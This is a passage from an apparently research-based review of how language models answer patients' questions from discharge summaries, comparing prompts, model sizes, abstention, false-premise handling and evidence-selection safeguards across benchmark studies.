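When writing answers, the open models MedGemma 27B and a medical version of Qwen3-8B came close to the commercial models. The typical gap between open and commercial models was wider in the other subtasks, where the open models depended much more on the prompt. In selecting evidence, some combinations of model and prompt scored zero because the program could not read the output format, though this kind of failure is easy to notice. In linking answers to evidence, worked examples clearly helped the open models, and MedGemma 27B averaged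 81.0 on the development cases, still behind the best commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.2 on the official test with no examples and a strict prompt that forbade inference, while the winning combination of three models scored 81.5.

A prompt tuned on a large cloud model may therefore not work as well on a hospital's local model. Majeedi and colleagues, for example, wrote their answer prompt for GPT-4.1, so the published prompt doesn't show how a 4-billion-parameter model would follow it.

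When Jonker and colleagues had models rewrite patients' questions, multiple rules in the same prompt interfered with one another, but the effect was small when averaged over 34 models. A prompt that required the patient's exact wording scored 75.3. Two later prompts with extra rules about including drug names and body parts and writing a single continuous sentence scored 73.4 and 73.2. A prompt that had the model pick out key medical phrases first scored 75.8.

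The most elaborate prompt, which combined this extraction step with two worked examples, raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its best score, 95.7, with this prompt. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 50.9, from 71.9 with the extraction step alone, and the medical model BioMistral 7B fell to 9.8. But MedGemma 4B also had its best score with the elaborate prompt, so small size alone does not explain the failures.

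These scores are somewhat doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same elaborate prompt scored 19.0 on the official test, where the best team scored only 31.2. A score of 95.7 would mean that the model had reproduced the clinicians' questions almost word for word. Jonker and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy could come from a difference between the two sets of cases, overfitting to the 20 cases, or an internal error.

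An internal error looks most likely, because Yurt and colleagues worked on the same 20 cases and found nothing unusual about them. Their best system for rewriting questions scored 23.5 in development and 22.9 on the test, using ROUGE, which measures shared words and word sequences.

One of Yurt and colleagues' systems also had an odd result in linking answers to evidence, scoring 25.7 in development and 74.8 on the test. They suspect the two sets of cases differ, but Jonker's team scored about 81 on both, which again suggests a scoring problem. Neither anomaly affects the official test results, but both show that a team's own development scores can be badly wrong unintentionally.

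Outside the competition, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* found that GPT-4o at first confused past events with the current visit, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. *Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation* reports that a small model wrote more coherent and clinically faithful notes with short, direct prompts than with long, descriptive ones. GPT-4 did well with the long revised prompts of Asgari and colleagues, so the best length may depend on the model, and a prompt still needs to be tested on the model it will be used with.

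### Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-120b

Yurt and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b answer the 20 development questions. This comparison is the most relevant one for a hospital with modest hardware. They used only the larger model in the official test, which had 47 cases.

| Score | Qwen3-4B, 20 cases | gpt-oss-120b, 20 cases | gpt-oss-120b, 47 test cases |
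|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| ROUGE | 15.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| SARI | 49.8 | 58.3 | 56.6 |
| BERTScore | 31.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 |
| AlignScore | 41.2 | 38.3 | 33.9 |
| Overall | 27.8 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

(The overall score on the test also includes a measure of shared medical terms, so it isn't quite comparable with the other two.)

The large model does better on every measure except AlignScore, where the small one leads by 2.9 points. The data don't support the conclusion that the small model writes less fluently but stays closer to the note.

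One reason is the text that AlignScore compares answers with. Yurt and colleagues don't specify this text, but they ran the official scoring scripts, and the Yale team describes those scores as comparisons with the clinician's answer. If so, a higher AlignScore means that the clinician's answer supports more of what the model wrote, and a model can raise its score by writing less. "You had surgery for an aneurysm" agrees with almost any reference answer to the aneurysm question, while a detailed account of the graft and the later closing of the chest may not, even if it is fully grounded in the note. The small model's low BLEU and ROUGE scores are consistent with shorter or vaguer answers, but equally with clumsy wording.

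The two models also differed in their input and number of steps. The large model received the patient's message, the clinician's short version of the question and the note, and answered in one step. The small model received only the message and the note, and worked in two steps. The clinician's version probably made it easier for the large model to produce an answer like the clinician's, so its advantage on the other scores may come partly from the input. The second step may have helped or harmed the small model. Separating these effects from the effect of size would require running both models in both set-ups.

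The gap between the two models could also be noise. The large model's AlignScore differs by 4.4 points between the development and test cases, which is more than that gap. Scores for single answers vary widely. In the dataset paper by Soni and Demner-Fushman, two of Llama 4's answers scored 1.5 and 56.0 against the clinicians' answers. If the difference between two models on one case has a standard deviation of 25 points, which seems a reasonable guess, the average difference over 20 cases has a standard error of 25/√20, or 5.6 points. That is about twice the observed gap. Both models ran at temperature 0.7, so a second run would have produced somewhat different answers.

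Nobody counted hallucinations in either model's answers. A clinician could check all 40 answers, 20 from each model, in a few hours, and would learn more about faithfulness from that than from all the scores in the table.

### What 20 or 47 cases can prove

Such a check would still leave a lot of uncertainty, even if it found no errors. Suppose a share *p* of a system's answers contain a hallucination, and the reviewers look at *n* independent cases. The probability that they find no errors is

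(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, one sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 cases the figure is 13.9%, so a system that gets roughly one answer in seven wrong could pass a 20-case test with no errors. For larger numbers of cases, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate |
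|---|---|
| 20 (development set) | 13.9% |
| 47 (2026 test set) | 6.2% |
| 100 (2025 test set) | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the cases resemble the questions the hospital will receive and that the reviewers miss nothing. Both assumptions are optimistic, because ArchEHR-QA uses shortened excerpts and the medical students often disagreed.

Choosing among prompts makes the problem worse. If eleven prompts all had a true error rate of 14%, each would have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 cases without an error. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 42%, and a team that picked that prompt would believe it was safe. The results are not independent, because the prompts are tested on the same cases, but the problem remains, so a prompt selected on one set of cases needs a final test on new ones.

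Comparing two prompts takes more cases than testing one. An estimated 4% to 14% of answers from 2025 systems contained a claim that the note refutes. If the note-only instruction halved the rate from 14% to 7%, researchers would need about 300 answers with the instruction and 300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rate fell from 4% to 2%, they would need about 1,140 of each. Using the same questions for both prompts should reduce these numbers somewhat. Counting unsupported claims as well as refuted ones should also reduce them, because unsupported claims are presumably more common.

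The missing experiment is feasible. Soni and Demner-Fushman's students rated 2,800 answers, several times as many as the first of these comparisons would require. The shortage of cases is a bigger obstacle than the work of rating, since ArchEHR-QA contains only 167.

### Larger tests of small models

A much bigger dataset, *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect of model size more clearly, though for a different task. The study tested 24 models on the discharge summaries of 967 patients from MIMIC-IV, one of the two databases behind ArchEHR-QA. The models answered 8,036 multiple-choice questions of the kind clinicians ask when they review a record. After each answer, the model had to choose which sections of which notes contained the information. Every question had five options, so guessing would give 20%. The table shows a selection of the results.

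| Model | Parameters | Right answer | Right source | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (cloud) | Not public | 98.3% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (cloud) | Not public | 97.9% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 billion | 95.9% | 79.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 92.8% | 71.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 89.9% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 88.1% | 70.7% | 63.0% |
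| Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | 91.1% | 66.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 88.8% | 59.1% | 53.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 billion | 83.0% | 44.8% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 62.1% | 49.5% | 31.2% |

Small models trail larger ones much more in finding the right source than in answering correctly. Qwen3-4B answers about as many questions correctly as MedGemma 27B but finds the right source 12 points less often. This is a problem for a hospital where clinicians check each draft, because a wrong citation sends them to the wrong part of the record. Yurt and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B linked answers to evidence no better than a baseline that cites every sentence, although that result comes from their doubtful development scores.

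Medical training did not help in Kim and colleagues' tests. MedGemma 27B did slightly worse than Gemma 3 27B, a general model built on the same foundation, and MedGemma 4B did much worse than Qwen3-4B. Jonker and colleagues present MedGemma 27B as evidence that models adapted to medicine can compete with large commercial ones. It may well compete, but these results suggest that the adaptation isn't the reason.

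The dataset provides limited evidence about the note-only instruction. Models choose from five options, so the test can't count hallucinations. In a smaller trial with free-text answers, the models ranked in nearly the same order, but GPT-5.4 graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers and did not check every claim against the notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions before medical experts revised them, which may favour Google's models. Many of the patients had several discharge summaries, and accuracy was about nine points lower for patients with five summaries than for those with one, so a system that supplies a single note has an easier task.

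*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 18 models explain a discharge note. Each model talked to a simulated patient, played by another language model, which then took a multiple-choice test on the note. Within a family, larger models generally did better. The simulated patients scored 53% after talking to the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 74% after talking to the one with 72 billion. But they scored 77% after talking to Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, and 72% after talking to GPT-4o. A hospital that can only run small models therefore has good reason to compare several families. The test rewards models for covering the note's contents, so a model that explained everything in the note but also invented two complications might still do well.

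Few hallucination rates are available for small models on hospital text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports rates of 23% to 25% for four models that summarised reports on the removal of blood clots from brain arteries. Its examples include errors by two models with 7 billion parameters. Of all hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body for a blood vessel and 31% gave the wrong name for the vessel that the doctors had reopened. Extra training on the task evidently did not make these models reliable. The reports contain many similar vessel names, however, so the rate may be lower for an ordinary discharge summary.

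### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers usually seems to worsen results on clinical text, although the technique is commonly used to improve them in mathematics and programming. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without this request for 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. With the request, scores fell for 82 models and rose by at most 2.2 points for the other 13. Weaker models generally lost more than stronger ones.

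The two models that Yurt and colleagues used for answers are exceptions to this pattern. When the prompt asked for reasoning, Qwen3-4B gained 2.2 points, the largest improvement of all, and reached 36.2. The much larger gpt-oss-120b lost 5.1 points and fell to 32.1, although it was about three points ahead of Qwen3-4B without that request. One sentence in the prompt can therefore change whether a small or a large model ranks higher, which is another reason not to read much into a comparison of the two models under different set-ups.

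Wu and colleagues found larger losses where the reasoning was longer, and smaller losses where it kept to medical concepts that appeared in the input. Numbers and abbreviations for tests were unusually common in the reasoning that led to wrong answers. They also used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning for hallucinations on three difficult diagnostic and prognostic tasks. It flagged 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning texts, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample agreed with nearly all the flags. Claims supported by medical knowledge did not count as hallucinations, so the count would probably be higher under a note-only rule.

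These are correlations, and harder cases may produce both longer reasoning and more errors. But longer reasoning could plausibly cause errors too, because an unsupported inference in an early step can reappear in the answer as if it came from the note.

Asgari and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Hallucinations rose from 9 with the first structured prompt to 54 when GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the clinical note from them. This is surprising, because a list of facts should keep the model close to its source. The list may have left out the context that showed who had said what, or which symptoms the patient had denied, so that the model had to reconstruct it. The increase is too large to attribute to chance, but this was one version of the method with one old model.

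Many newer models are trained with a built-in reasoning mode, which is different from asking for reasoning in the prompt. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 with this mode and 33.9 without it when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same mode made Qwen3-8B answer far more of the questions it should have declined. A hospital using a note-only system would have to test the mode separately on questions the note answers and questions it does not.

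## When the note is silent, incomplete or wrong

A model can follow the note-only instruction exactly and still give a useless or false answer, because the instruction does not improve the note itself. Discharge summaries leave out a lot that patients want to know. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), a clinician checked 50 summaries against a list of 46 questions. Summaries that listed the patient's medicines did not consistently give their purpose, their dose or the reason for a change.

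The gap may be much wider for warning signs. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models explain discharge notes to simulated patients in *DischargeBench*. They report that about 69% of necessary warning signs are missing from their notes. This figure comes from their instructions to the model that grades the conversations, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Declining, answering in part or filling the gap

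Suppose a note lists furosemide, 40 mg once a day, without a reason, and the patient asks what the tablet is for. The model can abstain by replying that the note does not give the purpose. It can answer in part, by giving the dose and adding that the reason is missing. Or it can guess, and write that furosemide removes the extra fluid caused by heart failure. That is a common reason for the drug, but doctors also prescribe it for swelling from liver or kidney disease, so the patient might wrongly conclude that she has heart failure. The partial answer is usually best, because the patient gets the information in the note and learns what to ask her doctor.

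To do this, the model has to recognise that something is missing. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define the condition as follows:

a question Q and a text C have sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C

A text can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false, so a note with the wrong dose is still sufficient for a question about the dose. A text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question calls for specialised knowledge that the text lacks. By the last criterion, many hospital notes are insufficient for patients' "why" questions.

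Joren and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by this definition and gave them to several models together with retrieved text. When the text was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined. The large models of the time did well when the text was sufficient, while smaller ones often answered wrongly or declined even then. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had particular trouble with insufficient text.

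Supplying text also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text did answer many of the questions.

All these models date from 2024. The study also allowed models to use their own knowledge, and they correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues count those answers as successes. Under a note-only rule, most of them would be hallucinations even though they are correct, so the study understates the problem for a hospital.

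Newer tests on clinical questions give very uneven results. In *M3* (2025), gpt-oss-20B, a smaller relative of the model Yurt and colleagues used, received 100 questions that a hospital database could not answer. It declined to answer 69. In 15 cases it gave general medical information instead, such as the side effects of the sedative propofol, and in 12 it matched the question to the wrong part of the database.

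Small models can decline to answer far less often. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave models medical multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Llama 3.2 3B never chose that option in the standard version of the test, though it got fewer than half the questions right. The test measures whether a model abstains when its own knowledge is insufficient, which is a different skill from detecting a gap in a note.

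A larger model will not necessarily abstain when it should, either. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested leading models on 4,214 questions about hospital records from two academic medical centres and instructed them to abstain when unsure. Abstention rates ranged from 0.2% for simple questions about medicines and events to 4.9% for questions about timing, even though accuracy fell to 62% on the questions that needed the most clinical reasoning.

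In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions that the patient's record did not answer. With the whole record in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 91% of them, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 75%, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini each declined 70%.

Such figures should be reported with the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, because a program that always declines would score 100% on the unanswerable ones. Partial answers are harder to evaluate because a model in these tests either answers or declines, whereas a 75-word reply to a patient can do both in different sentences.

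ArchEHR-QA is a weak test of whether a system declines to answer when the note doesn't contain the answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only notes that could serve as evidence for the patient's question, so few of its questions should be wholly unanswerable.

### Questions that rest on a mistake

A patient's question often assumes something that the note may omit or contradict. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) includes a history in which doctors held back the anticoagulant Coumadin because the site of a drainage tube might bleed, then restarted it within days. If the patient asked why the doctors had stopped Coumadin for good, any direct answer would be wrong. A good reply would point out that, according to the record, they restarted it.

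Doctors routinely correct such assumptions, and *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects real patients' questions that doctors answered this way. Language models do so less reliably. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), physicians rated answers to real questions from cancer patients. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 and social workers 3.20, but the physicians noticed that when a question contained a false assumption, the models often answered without correcting it.

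More recent models still have this weakness. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested widely used reasoning models on health, science and general knowledge. The models left 26% to 42% of false assumptions unchallenged, only slightly better than models without reasoning. The result also depended on how firmly the question stated the assumption, and a worried relative may state one very firmly.

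In those tests the model needs general knowledge to spot the mistake, whereas with a hospital note it has to compare the question with the record. Akinrele and colleagues tested this on 286 questions with unsupported premises and 714 answerable ones. The patient histories were synthetic conversations derived from MIMIC-IV records. The model received either as much of the history as it could take in or passages and extracted facts that a search program had selected for the question, and the table compares the two conditions.

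| Model | Answerable questions right, whole history | False premises rejected, whole history | Answerable questions right, selected material | False premises rejected, selected material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% | 12.2% | 65.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 16.8% | 65.8% | 19.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 17.1% | 66.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1% | 12.9% | 54.1% | 25.9% |

(Mistral-7B produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions with the whole history, so its figures for that condition mean little.)

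With selected material, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-8B answered about two thirds of the ordinary questions correctly but accepted most of the false premises. Mistral-7B did much better on the false premises. It also had the best score on the answerable questions, so it wasn't simply declining everything. Model size explains little, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama model rejected more false premises than Qwen3-8B.

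The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model graded the answers, and a second model disagreed with it on about a fifth of them. Questions about a single admission are closest to the single-note task. When given selected material, Qwen3-8B rejected 36% of the false premises in these questions, compared with 3% in questions that spanned several admissions.

The note-only instruction only partly helps with this. The Munich prompt forbids the model from repeating the patient's assumption as a fact from the record, but it doesn't require the model to point out the mistake. The model could reply that doctors held back Coumadin because of the bleeding risk, which the note supports, and leave the patient believing that the drug was stopped for good. An extra rule could require the model to mention any assumption in the question that the note does not support.

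That rule would need careful wording, because the patient may be right and the note wrong. "The note records that your doctors restarted Coumadin" is safer than "You are mistaken" and easier for a reviewer to check.

### Usefulness against strictness

The aneurysm case shows how restricting an answer strictly to the note can leave out an explanation the reader may need. Two sentences of the clinician's reference answer cite nothing in the note, one warning that an unrepaired rupture is fatal and the other stating that aneurysm repair can't be put on hold. Without them, the answer correctly tells the relative that the surgeons performed an emergency repair because the aneurysm had ruptured, but someone who doesn't know what a rupture means may still wonder why the operation was necessary.

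A compromise is to allow the explanation but label it:

"According to your father's record, surgeons operated because his aortic aneurysm had ruptured, and they repaired it with a tube graft. In general, though this is not from his record, a ruptured aorta causes severe internal bleeding and is usually fatal without immediate surgery."

With the label, a reviewer can check the first part against the note and judge the second on medical grounds. The relative can also see which statements are about this patient. The missing citations in the clinician's answer mark the same division, but few relatives would notice that they are missing.

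*DischargeBench* provides the best argument for allowing such explanations. Jang and colleagues had a language model judge every claim twice, once against the note and once on its medical merit. The examples in the table are theirs, except the first, which is adapted from one of theirs.

| What the note contains | Medically sound claim | Harmful claim |
|---|---|---|
| The same instruction | The correct dose of metoprolol | A dangerous instruction copied from the note |
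| Something incompatible | A harmless deviation | Metoprolol 500 mg a day where the note has 100 mg |
| Nothing on the subject | Call the office if you have a fever | Ibuprofen for a patient on an anticoagulant |

A strict note-only rule forbids everything in the bottom row, including the advice about fever, which could save a heart patient's life after surgery. Jang and colleagues therefore do not count sound advice as a fault when the note doesn't support it, because they argue that this would penalise the models' best safety behaviour.

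Their results also show why the rule is harder to relax safely for a small model. MedGemma 4B's rates were about a hundred times those of GPT-5.5, both for harmful advice on matters absent from the note (1.09% versus 0.01%) and for harmful contradictions of the note (1.95% versus 0.02%). The prompt told all the models not to speculate beyond the note. The grading model tended to flag harm where physicians did not, so the true rates are probably lower, but this is unlikely to explain the difference.

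An earlier study from the same group raises the question of strictness directly. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to explain discharge notes in conversation. They first trained it on synthetic dialogues, then rewarded it according to how many questions about the note a simulated patient answered correctly afterwards:

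R = (1/T) Σ_t r_t

Here T is the number of questions, and r_t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This formula does not penalise an invented claim as long as the simulated patient passes the test. The study describes three failures.

In the first, the chatbot asked the patient why methotrexate was no longer on the medication list. Methotrexate, a drug for cancer and autoimmune disease, was not in the note, but methadone, an opioid with a similar name, was. The simulated patient then claimed to remember that methotrexate had caused side effects. A real patient might also accept a false premise from the chatbot.

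The second failure led the researchers to ask whether strict adherence to the note is always best. The chatbot encouraged a patient, presumably in treatment for cancer, to keep taking "prescribed anti-nausea drugs", although the note listed none. The researchers regard this as a minimally harmful or even "positive" hallucination, because such drugs often make sense during cancer treatment. This is a weak example for their point because the chatbot presented the drugs as already prescribed, and a patient could waste time looking for them or worry about missed doses. General advice to ask about nausea medicine would have been useful.

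In the third failure, the chatbot advised a patient not to drive, although the note did not mention driving. The patient was taking Tegretol, an anti-seizure drug that can cause drowsiness. The researchers consider the advice a reasonable precaution but warn that unsolicited advice without clinical backing can do harm. The wording was also muddled, because it told the patient to avoid driving "once cleared medically", which is when driving should be safe again.

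These failures point to the main weakness of labels, which are only useful if the model can tell which of its claims come from the note. In the anti-nausea example, a small model failed to do this. If a model puts outside knowledge under "From your record", the label makes the error more convincing. General statements can also be wrong for the individual patient, as with ibuprofen and anticoagulants.

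Even clinicians overgeneralise. The reference answer's claim that aneurysm repair can't wait is true of a ruptured aneurysm, but doctors commonly monitor small, intact ones for years. The medical students gave credit for sound general knowledge, but none of these studies tested whether patients notice or understand a label.

Labelled explanation therefore seems defensible with a strong model and a clinician who reads every draft. With a small model, a hospital could instead have its staff write short explanations of common conditions and supply the relevant one with the note. The model and the reviewer would then have a source for both the patient's details and the explanation. This too would need testing, since the model could apply a correct explanation to a patient it doesn't fit.

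### Mistakes in the record

Keeping a model strictly to the note does not protect against errors in the note itself. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in notes from three AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note, and found them in a third of the notes. Because these were consultation notes drafted by software, the rate may not hold for discharge summaries written by doctors. But if a hospital uses one model to write notes and another to explain them, the second will repeat the first one's mistakes.

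In one of the consultations, a patient with diabetes recalled that their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was about 7.7%. The note recorded 7.0%, with no sign of uncertainty. If the patient later asked about the result, a note-only system would reply, "Your HbA1c was 7.0%." The system would cite the note correctly, and checking the reply against the note would not reveal the discrepancy. Because 7% is a common treatment target, the reply could reassure a patient whose diabetes needs attention.

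If the patient objected that the figure had been 7.7%, the same system would treat this as a false premise and correct it. The patient could also be misremembering, and only the laboratory report can show the correct figure.

Some errors are visible in the note. In another example, a scribe attributed breast cancer to a patient's mother when it was the maternal grandmother who had had it, which contradicted the note's own history section. A model could report the conflict by comparing the two passages, without outside knowledge. A third note gave a temperature of 13.7°C where the patient had reported 37°C. No one talking with a doctor could have a temperature that low, but recognising this takes basic medical knowledge, and a very strict prompt would have the model repeat the number.

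The most serious case is a note that contains a dangerous instruction. *DischargeBench*, by Jang and colleagues, has a category for harmful claims that the note supports, but its reported harm rates exclude these and count only the model's own errors. The very low rates for GPT-5.5 therefore don't measure how often it passes on harmful instructions from the note.

### An excerpt in place of the whole record

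A correct note can also mislead if the model receives only part of it. The ArchEHR-QA annotators knew the question when they removed irrelevant paragraphs, so the excerpts should retain most of what matters, but a hospital has to select text automatically, before anyone knows where the answer is. In a pilot for *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, a single question about a patient's history or risk factors drew on an average of 89 candidate sources, and the model classified fewer than half of them as usable.

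Wang and colleagues measured the effect by giving models either the patient's whole record or only the most recent visit. Besides the unanswerable questions, they asked four-option multiple-choice questions about documented treatments.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, last visit | Unanswerable questions declined, whole record | Treatment questions right, last visit | Treatment questions right, whole record |
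|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 14% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 75% | 37% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 70% | 36% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 70% | 30% | 87% |

When given only the last visit, the models were better at declining but missed most of the treatments. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it declined so often. Declining was correct given the text in its prompt, but it failed the patient because the answer was in the record.

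Supplying the text most relevant to the question works much better than supplying the most recent text. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the five visits that best matched the question, the models answered 86% to 94% of the treatment questions correctly and declined to answer 71% to 92% of the unanswerable ones, close to their results with the whole record.

The small models tested by Akinrele and colleagues even did better with selected material than with the whole history. Without Mistral-7B and its failed answers, the other three averaged 62% on answerable questions with selected material and 57% with the whole history. They also rejected more false premises, 25% compared with 14%. When Qwen3-8B received only the most recent text, its accuracy was 84% if the evidence was at most two visits back and 36% if it was more than twenty back. A long record probably contains more passages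 that resemble the answer without containing it, which could explain why these models accept more false premises when they receive the whole history.

When the text doesn't contain the answer, the reply should state this and name the document the model received. A patient told only "You have no follow-up appointment" could miss one recorded in another document. If the model received only an excerpt, the reply should refer to "the part of your discharge summary used for this answer".

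## Checks that can be added around the prompt

A hospital can supplement the note-only instruction with a program that chooses which note sentences the model receives, copies sentences from the note into the answer, or checks the finished answer against the note. Each of these safeguards targets particular errors, and most require running a model several times per question.

### Selecting evidence before the model writes

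An evidence selector picks out the numbered sentences in the note that seem to answer the question. The answering model then has less irrelevant text to confuse with the answer. But the selector may drop a sentence the answer needs. The model may then fill the gap from its training, or tell the patient that the information is missing.

In their dataset paper, Soni and Demner-Fushman had three models answer the same 100 questions in three ways. The table gives the overall scores, each the average of citation F1 and similarity to the clinicians' answers.

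| Method | Llama 3 | Llama 4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations together | 38.1 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Answer first, citations added afterwards | 40.3 | 42.3 | 40.7 |
| Answer from preselected sentences only | 35.5 | 36.1 | 37.6 |

Every model scored lowest with preselection, mainly because its answers cited less of the evidence. Llama 4 cited 48% of the essential sentences when it wrote the answer first and 33% when it worked from preselected sentences. Its citation precision rose slightly, from 57% to 59%. For all three models, AlignScore against the clinicians' answers was a little higher with preselection than with the answer-first method. The experiment shows that preselection can lose evidence. None of these scores measures unsupported claims, so the experiment does not show that preselection causes hallucinations, and preselection may have reduced them.

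The selector was also crude. It used a small model to turn the question and each note sentence into lists of numbers, then chose the sentences whose numbers were closest to the question's. A sentence about low oxygen levels and pneumonia may not resemble a question about antibiotics, even though it contains the reason for them.

The shared-task teams used large language models to select sentences and got better results. Majeedi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the sentences five times and kept those labelled essential in at least three runs. Their F1 of 63.7 was the best in the 2026 task. The selector still missed about a third of the essential sentences, and 40% of the sentences it chose were not essential, though nearly half of those were supplementary. The team estimates that selection alone takes 25 model calls per question.

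Supplying the whole note along with the selected sentences can limit the damage when the selection step drops a relevant one. In *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores every sentence from 1 to 5 for relevance, and the program keeps those with at least 4, or at least 3 if none reaches 4. The answer prompt contains the chosen sentences and the full note, with an instruction to prioritize the chosen sentences. The system came seventh in selecting evidence and fifth in writing answers. Including the full note brings irrelevant text back into the prompt, but it also lets the model find relevant sentences that the selection step missed.

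If a selection call fails, the same system falls back on using the first three sentences of the note as evidence. In the antibiotics case, the first sentence is only the heading "Discharge Instructions". A hospital system should stop and report the failure instead.

When several models or runs vote on the evidence, the voting rule also affects the result. In development tests for *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, keeping every sentence that at least one model chose found 64% of the essential sentences with 65% precision, while a majority vote found 42% with 73% precision. Keeping every chosen sentence seems safer, because the answering model can ignore an extra sentence but can't recover a missing one. High recall doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. The Yale system had the highest recall in the official evidence test, at 76%, but came thirteenth in writing answers.

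In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the steps by drafting answers before selecting evidence. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 first writes one or more candidate answers with citations. The model then uses these candidates and the note to label each sentence of the note, marking it essential only if the candidates would lack support without it. Finally, the model writes the answer from the essential sentences, sometimes adding supplementary ones. The idea is that it is easier to judge which sentences a particular answer relies on than which are relevant in general.

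This design came third in selecting evidence, with an F1 of 62.9 from a vote among seven runs. The best single run scored 59.7. Arvan and colleagues conclude that writing an answer first improves selection, but their runs also differed in the number of candidates and the amount of reasoning, so they could not isolate the effect. Majeedi and colleagues scored slightly higher by selecting evidence directly. The high answer-first scores in the dataset paper are also inconclusive, because those models only added citations to a finished answer and never rewrote it from the evidence.

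A wrong draft can also cause the selector to choose the wrong sentences. If the drafts explain the antibiotics as a precaution after a head injury, the selector will treat the sentences about the injury as essential and the one about pneumonia as dispensable. Writing several drafts makes this less likely only if some of them give the right reason.

The system needs at least three model calls per answer, plus any corrections. After each attempt, a program checks the length, citations and format, and if it finds an error, it sends the answer back with a description of the problem. On the test questions, only 64% of the answers passed at the first attempt, but all of them passed eventually. Length accounted for 95% of the errors, so even strong commercial models often broke one of the simplest rules in the prompt. The loop worked because a program can count words, but it can't recognise an invented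 complication in the same way.

### Filling a template with the note's own sentences

The strictest safeguard during generation takes most of the wording away from the model. Context-aware decoding only makes unsupported words less likely, whereas Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, had a program copy whole note sentences into the answer. Their system works in three steps:

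1. Google's Gemma 3 27B, or a much smaller classifier, selects the relevant sentences.
2. Gemma drafts a template for the answer, with places for these sentences.
3. A program inserts the sentences word for word, with their numbers.

Copying sentences from the note prevents invented findings, changed doses and dropped words such as "likely", but the answer can still include the wrong sentences, and the template can connect them wrongly. Both happened in an example that Kovács and colleagues give for the aneurysm question. The template begins, "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three sentences from the note follow. The first two describe the ruptured aneurysm and the emergency operation. The third describes the surgical wound as healing well, so the answer wrongly lists the healing wound as a reason for the surgery.

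Every copied sentence is grounded, but the template contains a false claim about the third one. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that a template can introduce such errors and recommend checking the template. A simpler remedy is a fixed introduction written by the hospital, such as "These sentences from your discharge summary may help to answer your question." This contains no claim about causes, but the patient has to work out the answer.

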